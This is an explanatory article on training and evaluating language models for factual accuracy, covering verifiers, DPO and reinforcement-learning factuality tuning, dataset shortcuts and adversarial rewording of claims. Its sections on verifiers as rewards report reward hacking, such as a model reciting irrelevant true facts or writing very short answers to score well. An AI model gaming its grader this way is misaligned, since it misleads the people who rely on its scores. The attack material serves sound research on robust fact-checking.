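# Adversarial and ambiguous inputs in language models fine-tuned for factuality

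## Factuality-focused models and how they are trained

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. A factuality-focused model is one fine-tuned for factual accuracy. Some of these models are verifiers, which take a claim, usually with some evidence, and return a verdict on it. Others are answering models, which produce factual statements themselves and are fine-tuned to produce fewer false ones.

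Most training examples for both have a clear claim, relevant evidence and one label that annotators agree on. Real inputs are often messier. People reword claims to mislead, plant false evidence, insist on a wrong answer, or ask questions that have several reasonable readings. Researchers have worked on two main remedies. Calibration brings a model's stated confidence into line with how often it is right, and abstention means withholding a definite answer.

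A verifier receives a claim, such as the true sentence "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris," and has to label it. An answering model receives a question or a request for a short biography of the cellist, and has to produce the birthplace itself.

### From claim to verdict

Automated fact-checking usually runs in four stages, described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025). The system picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence for them, predicts a verdict on each and, in some versions, writes a justification. For the Yo-Yo Ma claim, retrieval should bring up his encyclopedia entry, and the verdict model should match the claim to the sentence that gives his birthplace.

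The best-known version of the task comes from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and turned them into short claims about a single fact. They then altered the claims, for example by negating them, swapping in another person or place, or making them more general. In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the source sentence gave each claim one of three labels:

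- *Supported*: the selected Wikipedia sentences give strong reason to believe the claim.
- *Refuted*: they give stronger reason to believe that it is false.
- *Not enough information*: nothing in Wikipedia settles it either way.

For the first two labels, annotators also recorded the sentences that justified their choice, known as gold evidence. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because the labels describe how a claim relates to Wikipedia, not whether it is true. They also asked annotators to read the evidence strictly. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because she could hold both citizenships, so the right label is *not enough information*.

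Thorne and colleagues' baseline system retrieved the five Wikipedia pages closest to the claim in wording, kept the five closest sentences, and passed these to a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The system got 31.87% of test claims right when it also had to return correct evidence, and 50.91% when only the label counted, where guessing would give about 33%. Retrieval was the main problem. In a sample of 961 errors, the system had found no correct evidence in 58% of cases. When they gave this model the correct evidence, it labelled between 81% and 88% of development claims correctly, depending on how they had built its training examples for the third label.

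With the arrival of language models, verifiers were often given a sentence generated by another model and a document that should support it, such as the article behind a summary, rather than a human-written sentence and all of Wikipedia. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained small verifiers for this task. They used only two labels, supported and unsupported, because outright contradictions were rare in their benchmark. These labels don't distinguish contradiction from missing information. The claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris would be labelled "unsupported" whether the document said he was born in Lyon or never mentioned his birth.

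MiniCheck's training set has 35,000 examples. About 21,000 are examples that earlier models got wrong, taken from ANLI, an existing dataset on whether one text follows from another. The other 14,000 are synthetic and were made by two procedures. In the first, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, the pair might be "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the same city as his sister" and "His sister was born in Paris". GPT-4 then writes one document containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and another with one of them missing, which usually does not. The second procedure starts from human-written documents and deletes sentences one at a time. Both procedures pair the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't, and the label depends on a single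 sentence in the document.

The best resulting model, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) over ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

That near-tie had ended by 2025, when *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues) compared a later, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with general models given nine worked examples in the prompt. On the paper's cleaned-up benchmark, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7 and MiniCheck 81.2 (macro F1, which averages a score for each label). Most of the gap came from claims that take several steps of reasoning. Adding 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples to the training of a similar small model raised its score from 81.1 to 83.8. The main argument for fine-tuned verifiers is therefore now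 their lower cost. It is less settled whether small verifiers should write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The models in *ThinknCheck* (2026) that did so scored 20.6 points higher than a version that did not, while Seo and colleagues found that their own model was equally accurate either way.

### Factuality tuning, step by step

An answering model has no claim in front of it to label, so its developers need some other signal of truth to train on. Human labels are expensive: checking one model-written biography takes a professional about nine minutes. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the whole process:

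1. They sample several answers to each prompt from the model, for instance ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris", and an automatic method gives each claim a truthfulness score. The answer's score is the average over its claims.
3. Every two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair, in which the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one. Ten answers give 45 pairs, minus any ties.
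4. They train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The scoring step has two versions. In the first, a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compares each claim with Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and a language model answers it 20 times. If 17 of the 20 answers are "Paris", the score is 0.85. This version relies on models answering more consistently when they are right. Because the score measures only how consistent the answers are, a claim that named Lyon would also get 0.85.

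DPO then adjusts the model to lower the following loss for each pair:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when $g(y_w)$ rises relative to $g(y_l)$. It does not include the truthfulness scores, so a preferred answer with nine of ten claims correct counts the same whether the other answer had eight correct or two.

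With Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the Wikipedia-based version produced biographies with an average of 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect claims, compared with 19.0 and 6.4 for Meta's own chat version. The version without reference text also cut errors to about two per biography, but left only 11.3 correct claims. Because the same Wikipedia checker supplied both the training signal and the test score, Tian and colleagues also had people check answers from the earlier Llama 1. By their count, accuracy on biographies still rose from 58% to 85%. The models were small, though, and the biography test covered only 59 people, all well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

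### What developers do now

This recipe is the historical starting point. Current work combines three training methods, often one after another.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate target responses. If those responses contain facts the model never properly learned, it learns to produce plausible claims even when it lacks the knowledge, so some developers now trim the targets to what the model already knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked the base model five questions about each fact in the training data and removed those it could not recall consistently. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 36% to 56%. The model also declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and produced about half as many supported claims in total.

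Preference methods such as DPO train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, which developers usually collect once, before training starts. Reinforcement learning instead samples new answers from the model during training, scores them with a reward function and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried all three on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their first attempts rewarded only the accuracy and number of claims, and the model found ways around that. When someone asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and went on to recite correct facts about immigration law. The final reward adds a bonus when a second model prefers the answer to one from the starting model. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

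| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and reinforcement learning end up about equally accurate but differ in how useful their answers are. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a coarser reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, however, this reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while DPO reduced it only to 53.4%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treated these two reinforcement-learning methods as the representative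 baselines for long answers.

It is doubtful how much of this holds up elsewhere. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods, including the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. On a common benchmark, none significantly beat the untrained model except in two results on long answers, and the choice between DPO-style and reinforcement learning mattered little. They trained only small add-on weights and gave the *Learning to Reason* method a tenth of its published training steps, so their result does not refute the original one, but it suggests that the published gains depend a good deal on the setup.

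### Verifiers as graders and reward models

Verifiers supply the reward or preference labels for training answering models, and they also grade the trained models. If a verifier wrongly accepts "Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist", biographies containing that sentence score higher than they should and are preferred in more comparisons, so training makes the sentence more likely. If the verifier used for grading has the same weakness, the results will not show the error.

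*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides direct evidence that models in training exploit such weaknesses. The weaker of two verifiers agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of decisions about medical and science answers. When this verifier supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Using a verifier with 92% agreement narrowed the gap but did not close it.

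Amatya and colleagues found that standard graders of factual answers credit any claim supported by evidence, even if it is irrelevant. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that give long answers. The all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues gives no partial credit, but it can also be exploited. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak, their model learned to write very short answers, which contain little that a verifier could contradict.

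Some of these problems may be detectable before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task about access rules in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. An audit of the verifier alone, plus a short pilot run, predicted what kind of behavior training would produce. Open-ended factual writing has no exact reward to compare against.

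### Why a correct answer may not come

A model may fail to say that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris because it lacks that fact, even though the question is clear. This is a knowledge gap. If asked the question 20 times, the model might give a mix of answers, such as Paris, Boston and Taipei. It would be better to say "I don't know" or look up the answer.

A model that knows the facts can still give inconsistent answers when the input is unclear. Tian and colleagues had to guard against this when they turned claims into questions. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, because the question does not specify an instrument. This calls for a clearer question rather than more knowledge. Verifiers face the same difficulty with a claim such as "David Beckham was with United", an example from Thorne and colleagues, because "United" could refer to many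 entries in Wikipedia, including airlines.

Someone may also be trying to mislead the model. Liu and colleagues sort attacks on fact-checking systems by whether the attacker tampers with the claim, the evidence, or the two as a pair. An attacker could phrase the birthplace claim so oddly that retrieval misses the right page, or plant a page that names Lyon. The claim is still true, so the correct verdict is still *supported*. But if all 20 answers draw on the planted page, they may all name Lyon, and a check that looks only for disagreement among answers would pass them.

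## What clean claim data does not teach

Researchers trace many of these failures to gaps in the training data. They have tested some of the proposed causes in controlled experiments. Others are plausible but have little direct evidence.

### Claims that give away the label

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to choose one of FEVER's three labels from the claim alone. BERT got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The leading system from the FEVER competition, which also had the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher.

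The cause was the annotators' habit of negating true sentences, which made negative phrases a sign that a claim was refuted. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" fell in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues found such phrases by ranking them on local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l)\cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $w$ is a phrase and $l$ is a label. The score is high when a phrase is common and appears with one label much more often than that label's overall share would predict. The highest-scoring phrases were associated with the same labels in the development set, so a model that had learned these associations would do well there too.

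A claim-only model's accuracy might also come from knowledge of the world. To check, researchers trained an older model on claims alone, once with word representations learned from a large text collection and once with random ones. The model scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so knowledge of the world seems to explain little of the result.

They then built a test on which the claim alone is useless. For each original claim and evidence sentence, they wrote a second pair that has the same label but states a contrary fact. Crossing the two pairs gives four combinations:

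| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor" | supported | refuted |
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor" | refuted | supported |

In the symmetric test, every claim appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence can only get 50%. A BERT verifier with access to the evidence scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the test's newly written pairs. The competition's leading system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Part of the drop may come from models relying on memorized facts rather than the evidence provided, because much of the new evidence is false in the real world.

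Datasets other than FEVER are also affected. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model given only the claims in MultiFC and Liar-Plus did better than one also given the accompanying text, although that text is not evidence in FEVER's sense.

### Two ways to remove the shortcut

One response is to change the training procedure. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to claims in which a give-away phrase occurs with an unexpected label. This raised BERT's score on the new pairs by 3.3 points and lowered its ordinary score by 1.6. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) instead used a claim-only model alongside the main one. The training loss combines their predictions, so the main model learns little from examples whose labels can be predicted from the claim alone. The better of two versions added 9.8 points on the symmetric test.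 *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a deliberately weak one, so researchers did not have to identify the bias beforehand. Accuracy on the symmetric test rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. With all three methods, scores on the new pairs or the symmetric test remain far below the same models' scores on ordinary claims.

Changing the data worked better. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits. Annotators reviewed about 305,000 edited sentences and judged that 107,000 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, where possible, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds. For instance, if an edit raises a country's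 count of confirmed coronavirus cases, the old sentence refutes the claim that there are "more than" some number between the two counts, and the new sentence supports it. Including pairs made by altering FEVER evidence, the dataset has almost 489,000 claim-evidence pairs.

Since the two versions of the evidence are nearly identical, a model has to find the detail that differs. These are the results for the larger of two ALBERT models, which are compact relatives of BERT. The last column shows how often the verdict changed when the evidence changed in a way that should change it:

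| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric test | Claims written to fool FEVER models | Verdict changes with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 87.1% | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8% | 89.8% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1% | 94.8% | 80.9% | 90.9% |

Adding MNLI, a large general dataset on whether one text follows from another, helped much less. In a further experiment, the training set stayed at 100,000 examples while VitaminC's share grew, and scores on the two harder tests rose as it did. The gain therefore comes from the kind of example and not just the number.

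The table also shows that a model trained only on FEVER reached 87.1% on the symmetric test. Two years earlier, BERT had scored 58.3% on the new pairs. The two papers may have used different pairs, but a better base model probably removed a good part of the problem without any new data.

Claim-only shortcuts still appear in newer datasets. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier that only counts words in the claim. It beat random guessing by 6.5 points of macro F1 on SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, and by 26.7 points on ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about climate with scientific abstracts. Some of this advantage over guessing probably reflects real knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B, with no evidence and no fine-tuning on the task, labelled 53.9% of ClimateCheck claims correctly, compared with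 34.9% for random guessing, and it cannot have learned the give-away phrases from ClimateCheck's training split.

### Unclear claims that never reach the model

Dataset builders deliberately leave out unclear claims. The annotators of VitaminC had to write claims that make sense on their own, and the builders dropped edited sentences that lacked context. For their benchmark, Seo and colleagues had a language model read each statement without its document and threw out any that it called ambiguous or unverifiable. One example is "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

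The filter removed about 42% of the statements, and human annotators then set aside 9% of the rest as ambiguous. In a separate check on 100 statements from each source, the filter kept 94 from one dataset and only 15 from another. The filter was strict by design, so these figures overstate how many statements are unclear.

Training corrects a model only on the inputs it includes. If ambiguous claims such as "This is not considered overpopulation" are filtered out, training never penalizes a verifier for guessing what "this" refers to and returning a firm verdict. A test set filtered the same way will not reveal the problem either.

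Filtering still makes sense, because accuracy means little when people cannot agree on the right answer. When two annotators relabelled a sample of errors for Usmanova and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team therefore treats differences of less than about 5 points between systems as noise.

The evidence that filtering causes failures is weak. The obvious experiment is to train the same model twice, with and without the discarded claims, but neither Seo and colleagues nor the VitaminC paper did this.

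### Labels that leave no room for doubt

Suppose six of ten annotators call a claim supported and four call it refuted. A dataset could keep the votes, but most record only the majority label. This matters because of the loss that verifiers usually train on, which is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the recorded label. With the votes kept, the average loss for this claim is

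$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1 - p),$$

where $p$ is now the probability of "supported", and it is lowest at $p = 0.6$. With only the majority label, the loss is $-\log p$, which keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1. Training then pushes the model towards certainty on a claim that divided the annotators.

Two-label schemes such as MiniCheck's add to the problem. Seo and colleagues also scored their models on two labels, so although their training data labeled contradicted and unsettled claims separately, the final score does not reward telling them apart.

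A third label, *not enough information*, helps only if its training examples are realistic. FEVER has no gold evidence for claims with this label, so anyone who trains on it has to supply some. Schuster and colleagues took a random sentence from the article that best matched the claim's wording. For the claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, this might be a sentence about his record sales. A model trained this way can learn that the label means "the sentence is about something else". A harder case is an on-topic sentence that almost settles whether the claim is true, such as one saying that he spent his early childhood in Paris.

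VitaminC has about 69,000 examples closer to that case. Annotators used the label *not enough information* when an edit changed a fact without producing an outright contradiction. Sentences with this label therefore often differ by only a few words from sentences that settle the claim.

Results on real datasets fit this explanation but do not prove it. In their error analysis, Usmanova and colleagues found confusion between *refuted* and *not enough information* on all four of their datasets. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims checked against web pages, the best system had 70.9% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 48.2. A gap that wide means it did badly on the rarer labels, here *not enough information* and *conflicting evidence*. However, annotator disagreement or the small number of examples could cause the same confusion. The symmetric test cannot help distinguish these explanations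 because it leaves out *not enough information*.

### Claims and evidence unlike those in training

A verifier can also fail because its training data lacks the kind of reasoning that a claim requires. Seo and colleagues created multi-step training examples for this reason and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B into a verifier called ClearCheck. They trained a comparison model on 57,000 examples from ANLI, where the evidence is usually a single short passage. ClearCheck's training data added the 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples, which combine facts from several documents.

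To make these examples, a larger Llama model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs". It generates a question about that fact ("What is a computer program?") and answers the question from a second article. Repeating this produces a chain of facts, which the model uses to write a statement that needs several documents to verify. For negative examples, the researchers remove some of the documents or change a detail in the statement.

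| Test data | ANLI only | ANLI and multi-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.1 | 83.8 |
| CoverBench (tables, structured data, long reasoning) | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| HoVer (facts from several articles) | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| SciFact | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| AggreFact (eleven mostly simpler sets) | 80.8 | 81.1 |

The scores are macro F1. The gains are largest where the claims require several steps, as expected if coverage was the problem. ClearCheck scores 69.0 on CoverBench in a second breakdown in the same paper, so the exact size of the gain there is uncertain.

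The extra, harder examples seem to have helped only when the training also included written-out reasoning. ClearCheck is trained to give each verdict in two forms, directly and after written-out reasoning. When the researchers trained on the same claims with direct verdicts only, the overall score was 80.9, no better than with ANLI alone.

A model trained on one dataset may do poorly on another, even when the claims are simple. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, the larger ALBERT model scored 96.5% on FEVER after training on it, but only 38% on MNLI, which also has three labels. A model trained only on VitaminC scored 79% on MNLI. FEVER's artificial third label may be partly responsible, since MNLI's neutral examples are mostly on topic.

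Usmanova and colleagues studied complete systems, including retrieval. Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition, scored a macro F1 of 70.0 on SciFact and 31.5 on ClimateCheck, where random guessing scores 32.8. Both datasets have the same three labels, so the scores are roughly comparable.

Most of that collapse probably happened during retrieval, before the verdict. Sanctuary's top five results contained 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck, where the collection is about 75 times larger and informal posts share few words with scientific prose. Giving two Llama models gold evidence instead of retrieved passages improved their accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets.

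The verdict models did not handle the poor evidence well either. On ClimateCheck, adding retrieved passages to the claim, with the same model and prompt, lowered accuracy by 24.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.4 for the 70B version. On AVeriTeC, adding passages raised accuracy by 21.6 and 6.8 points, respectively. Neither Llama model was fine-tuned as a verifier, so narrow fact-checking data cannot explain the losses. Usmanova and colleagues did fine-tune other transformers, but gave them only claims, so the study does not directly test whether a verifier fine-tuned to use evidence transfers.

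### Answers the model did not know

In models that answer questions, the suspected cause of hallucination is training on facts the model does not know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2.

To find out which questions the model could already answer, the researchers gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of the answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then trained the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

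The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes they did. A simple linear formula described the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. When half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points, close to the observed fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered beforehand was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end of training.

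Stopping early and removing the unknown facts are therefore both remedies. A third approach was to replace the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and long training no longer lowered that accuracy. But this is only about 36 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 43 for the model trained on the original answers and stopped early.

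Training only on the cleanest examples can reduce accuracy, at least in models that answer questions, which bears on whether to filter out unclear claims. Training on facts that the model got right some of the time gave better overall accuracy than training only on facts it always got right (43.6% against 40.5%). It also raised accuracy on other half-known facts from 60.1% to 69.9%.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in longer answers. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents, then trained the same model on each set. The biographies written with documents were more accurate, with 55.4% of their claims correct against 39.1%. Yet the model trained on them was less accurate, at 35.7% against 37.9%. The effect was larger with DPO, where accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred answers came from the version with documents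 and the rejected ones from the model itself.

FLAME's remedy is to train the model on its own answers when a request calls for facts and on human answers otherwise. Llama 2 70B trained this way reached 49.5% accuracy in biographies, compared with 44.7% when trained only on human answers.

A later test did not reproduce the benefit. When Becker and colleagues applied FLAME to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, 34.0% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model's own answers contain errors, and small models make more of them. Removing unsupported claims from the self-written answers raised the share of supported claims to 42.3%.

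Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known facts directly, and kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused (of 500) | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

This confirms that unknown facts matter, but the effect is not the linear one that Gekhman and colleagues found. Raising the share of known facts from zero to half made almost no difference. Results improved only when all the unknown facts were removed, and there were then many more refusals.

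### Guessing or forgetting

Researchers disagree about why training a model on facts it doesn't know harms it. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. In their tests, training on unknown facts of one kind, such as the locations of places, also worsened answers to other kinds of question, such as who founded a company.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts interfere with old ones. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mix of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4, while names made partly of code fell in between. If the model were learning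 to guess, realistic names and codes should have done equal harm.

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a set of links between subjects and answers. Each subject has an internal representation, which is a vector $k$. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score for "Greece" when the question is about Milan:

$$\text{change in score} = \text{push towards Greece} \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}}, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

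The last term measures how similar the two representations are. It is small for a random code, so the same lesson hardly affects Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related symptom in its literature review: after learning new facts, models give the newly learned answers higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

The interference account is stronger for facts the model used to know, the only ones Kaplan and colleagues measured. It does not explain why a model invents details about people it never knew anything about. The refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment fit learned guessing better, since all the training sets contained the same number of refusals and only the share of known facts differed.

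### When fine-tuning itself is to blame

A fine-tuned model that fails on a misleading claim may fail because of its fine-tuning, because it is small, or because the claim is hard. Separating these requires the same base model before and after fine-tuning, on both clean and altered inputs. If $C$ is accuracy on the clean inputs and $A$ accuracy on the altered ones, the quantity of interest is

$$(C_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (C_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{before}}).$$

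A positive value means fine-tuning widened the drop. This can happen just because clean accuracy rose, so $A_{\text{after}}$ falling below $A_{\text{before}}$ is the stronger sign of damage.

The symmetric test cannot compare BERT before and after fine-tuning, because BERT gives no verdicts until someone fine-tunes it. The VitaminC experiments hold the base model fixed and vary the training data. They show that some training data is better than other data, but not that fine-tuning made anything worse.

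Kaplan and colleagues provide the closest evidence for models that answer questions, though they tested ordinary questions rather than altered ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% before falling by about 15 points. A control model trained only on known facts ended at 95.8%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model reduced the drop to about 2 points while still letting the model learn the new facts. Fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples also did much less damage, lowering accuracy from 82.0% to 79.5%.

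The before-and-after figures in *FLAME* are harder to interpret. Llama 2 70B got 53.1% of biographical claims right before fine-tuning and 44.7% after training on human answers. But the base model had example biographies in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model wrote much longer answers, with about 48 claims each compared with the base model's 29.

Seo and colleagues also report verifier scores for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. With nine worked examples in the prompt, it had an overall macro F1 of 73.9, compared with 81.1 after fine-tuning on ANLI, so the fine-tuning clearly helped. But it may have hurt performance on CoverBench, where the untuned model scored 63.7 and the ANLI-trained one 58.5. These two scores come from separate tables that do not quite agree for other models, so the gap is only weak evidence of harm. If it is real, fine-tuning on short passages reduced the model's ability to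 check complex documents, and the multi-step examples restored it.

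## Adversarially reworded claims

An attacker who cannot change the evidence or the model can still reword a claim. For example, a verifier may correctly label the false claim "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Lyon" as *refuted*. If the verdict changes to *supported* when the claim is reworded as "Lyon is the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma", the verifier has made a mistake. But the verdict should change if the rewrite is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in France", because that claim is true.

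A valid attack changes a claim's wording without changing the correct verdict or making the claim unreadable to a person. According to Liu and colleagues, these conditions are meant to ensure that errors come from flawed reasoning and not just from noisy text. Some studies also reverse a claim's meaning, for example by adding "not", and change the label to match. Those edits test whether a verifier notices small changes that affect the verdict, which is a different skill from ignoring changes that don't.

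### Scoring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i, E_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

$C$ is the set of claims that the verifier judged correctly before the attack, $x'_i$ is the reworded version of claim $i$, $E_i$ is its evidence, and $y_i$ is the correct verdict on the original claim. The verifier's verdict on the reworded claim is $f(x'_i, E_i)$, and the term in the sum is 1 when that verdict differs from $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The formula counts errors accurately only if $y_i$ is still correct after the rewording. For "born in France", $y_i$ is no longer correct, so a correct verdict on the reworded claim raises the attack's score.

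Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed two measures that discount invalid attacks. People inspect about 100 claims from each attack $a$ and estimate $c_a$, the share that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. If $q_{s,a}$ is the score of system $s$ on attack $a$, between 0 and 1, then

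$$\text{potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}(1 - q_{s,a}), \qquad \text{resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_a c_a\, q_{s,a}}{\sum_a c_a}.$$

An attack's potency is the average shortfall from a perfect score across all systems in the set $S$, multiplied by the share of the attack's claims that are valid. A system's resilience is its average score over the attacks, with more weight on attacks that produce more valid claims.

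The researchers applied these measures to six fact-checking systems, four of them the best from the first FEVER competition:

| Claims | Average shortfall | Valid claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unmodified | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Changed by rules learned from a model's errors | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Paraphrased automatically | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

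Automatic paraphrasing was the most potent attack before the correction for invalid claims and the least potent after it. Two-thirds of the claims it produced were invalid, for instance because it had picked a synonym for the wrong sense of a word or replaced a name with a pronoun. Unmodified claims also have a high potency, because the measure includes errors that the systems make without any attack. Only the hand-written rules had a higher potency than unmodified claims.

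The systems ranked differently on resilience than in the competition. The fourth-place system scored 58.7%, ahead of the winner's 51.1%. But it labelled most of the attacked claims *not enough information*, which raised its score because FEVER requires no evidence for that label. High resilience can therefore come from defaulting to this label as well as from understanding the claim.

Potency can also be misleading because it relies on averages. Suppose half of an attack's claims are valid and a system gets half of all the claims wrong. The potency is 0.25, but if every error falls on an invalid claim, the system got every valid claim right and the attack never worked. Ruling this out requires checking the validity of each claim.

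### Kinds of rewording

Attacks differ in how much of the claim they change and in which stage of fact-checking they disturb:

| What changes | Example | Stage most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "Yo-Yo Ma was bron in Paris" | Verdict, since the model no longer recognises the word; also keyword search |
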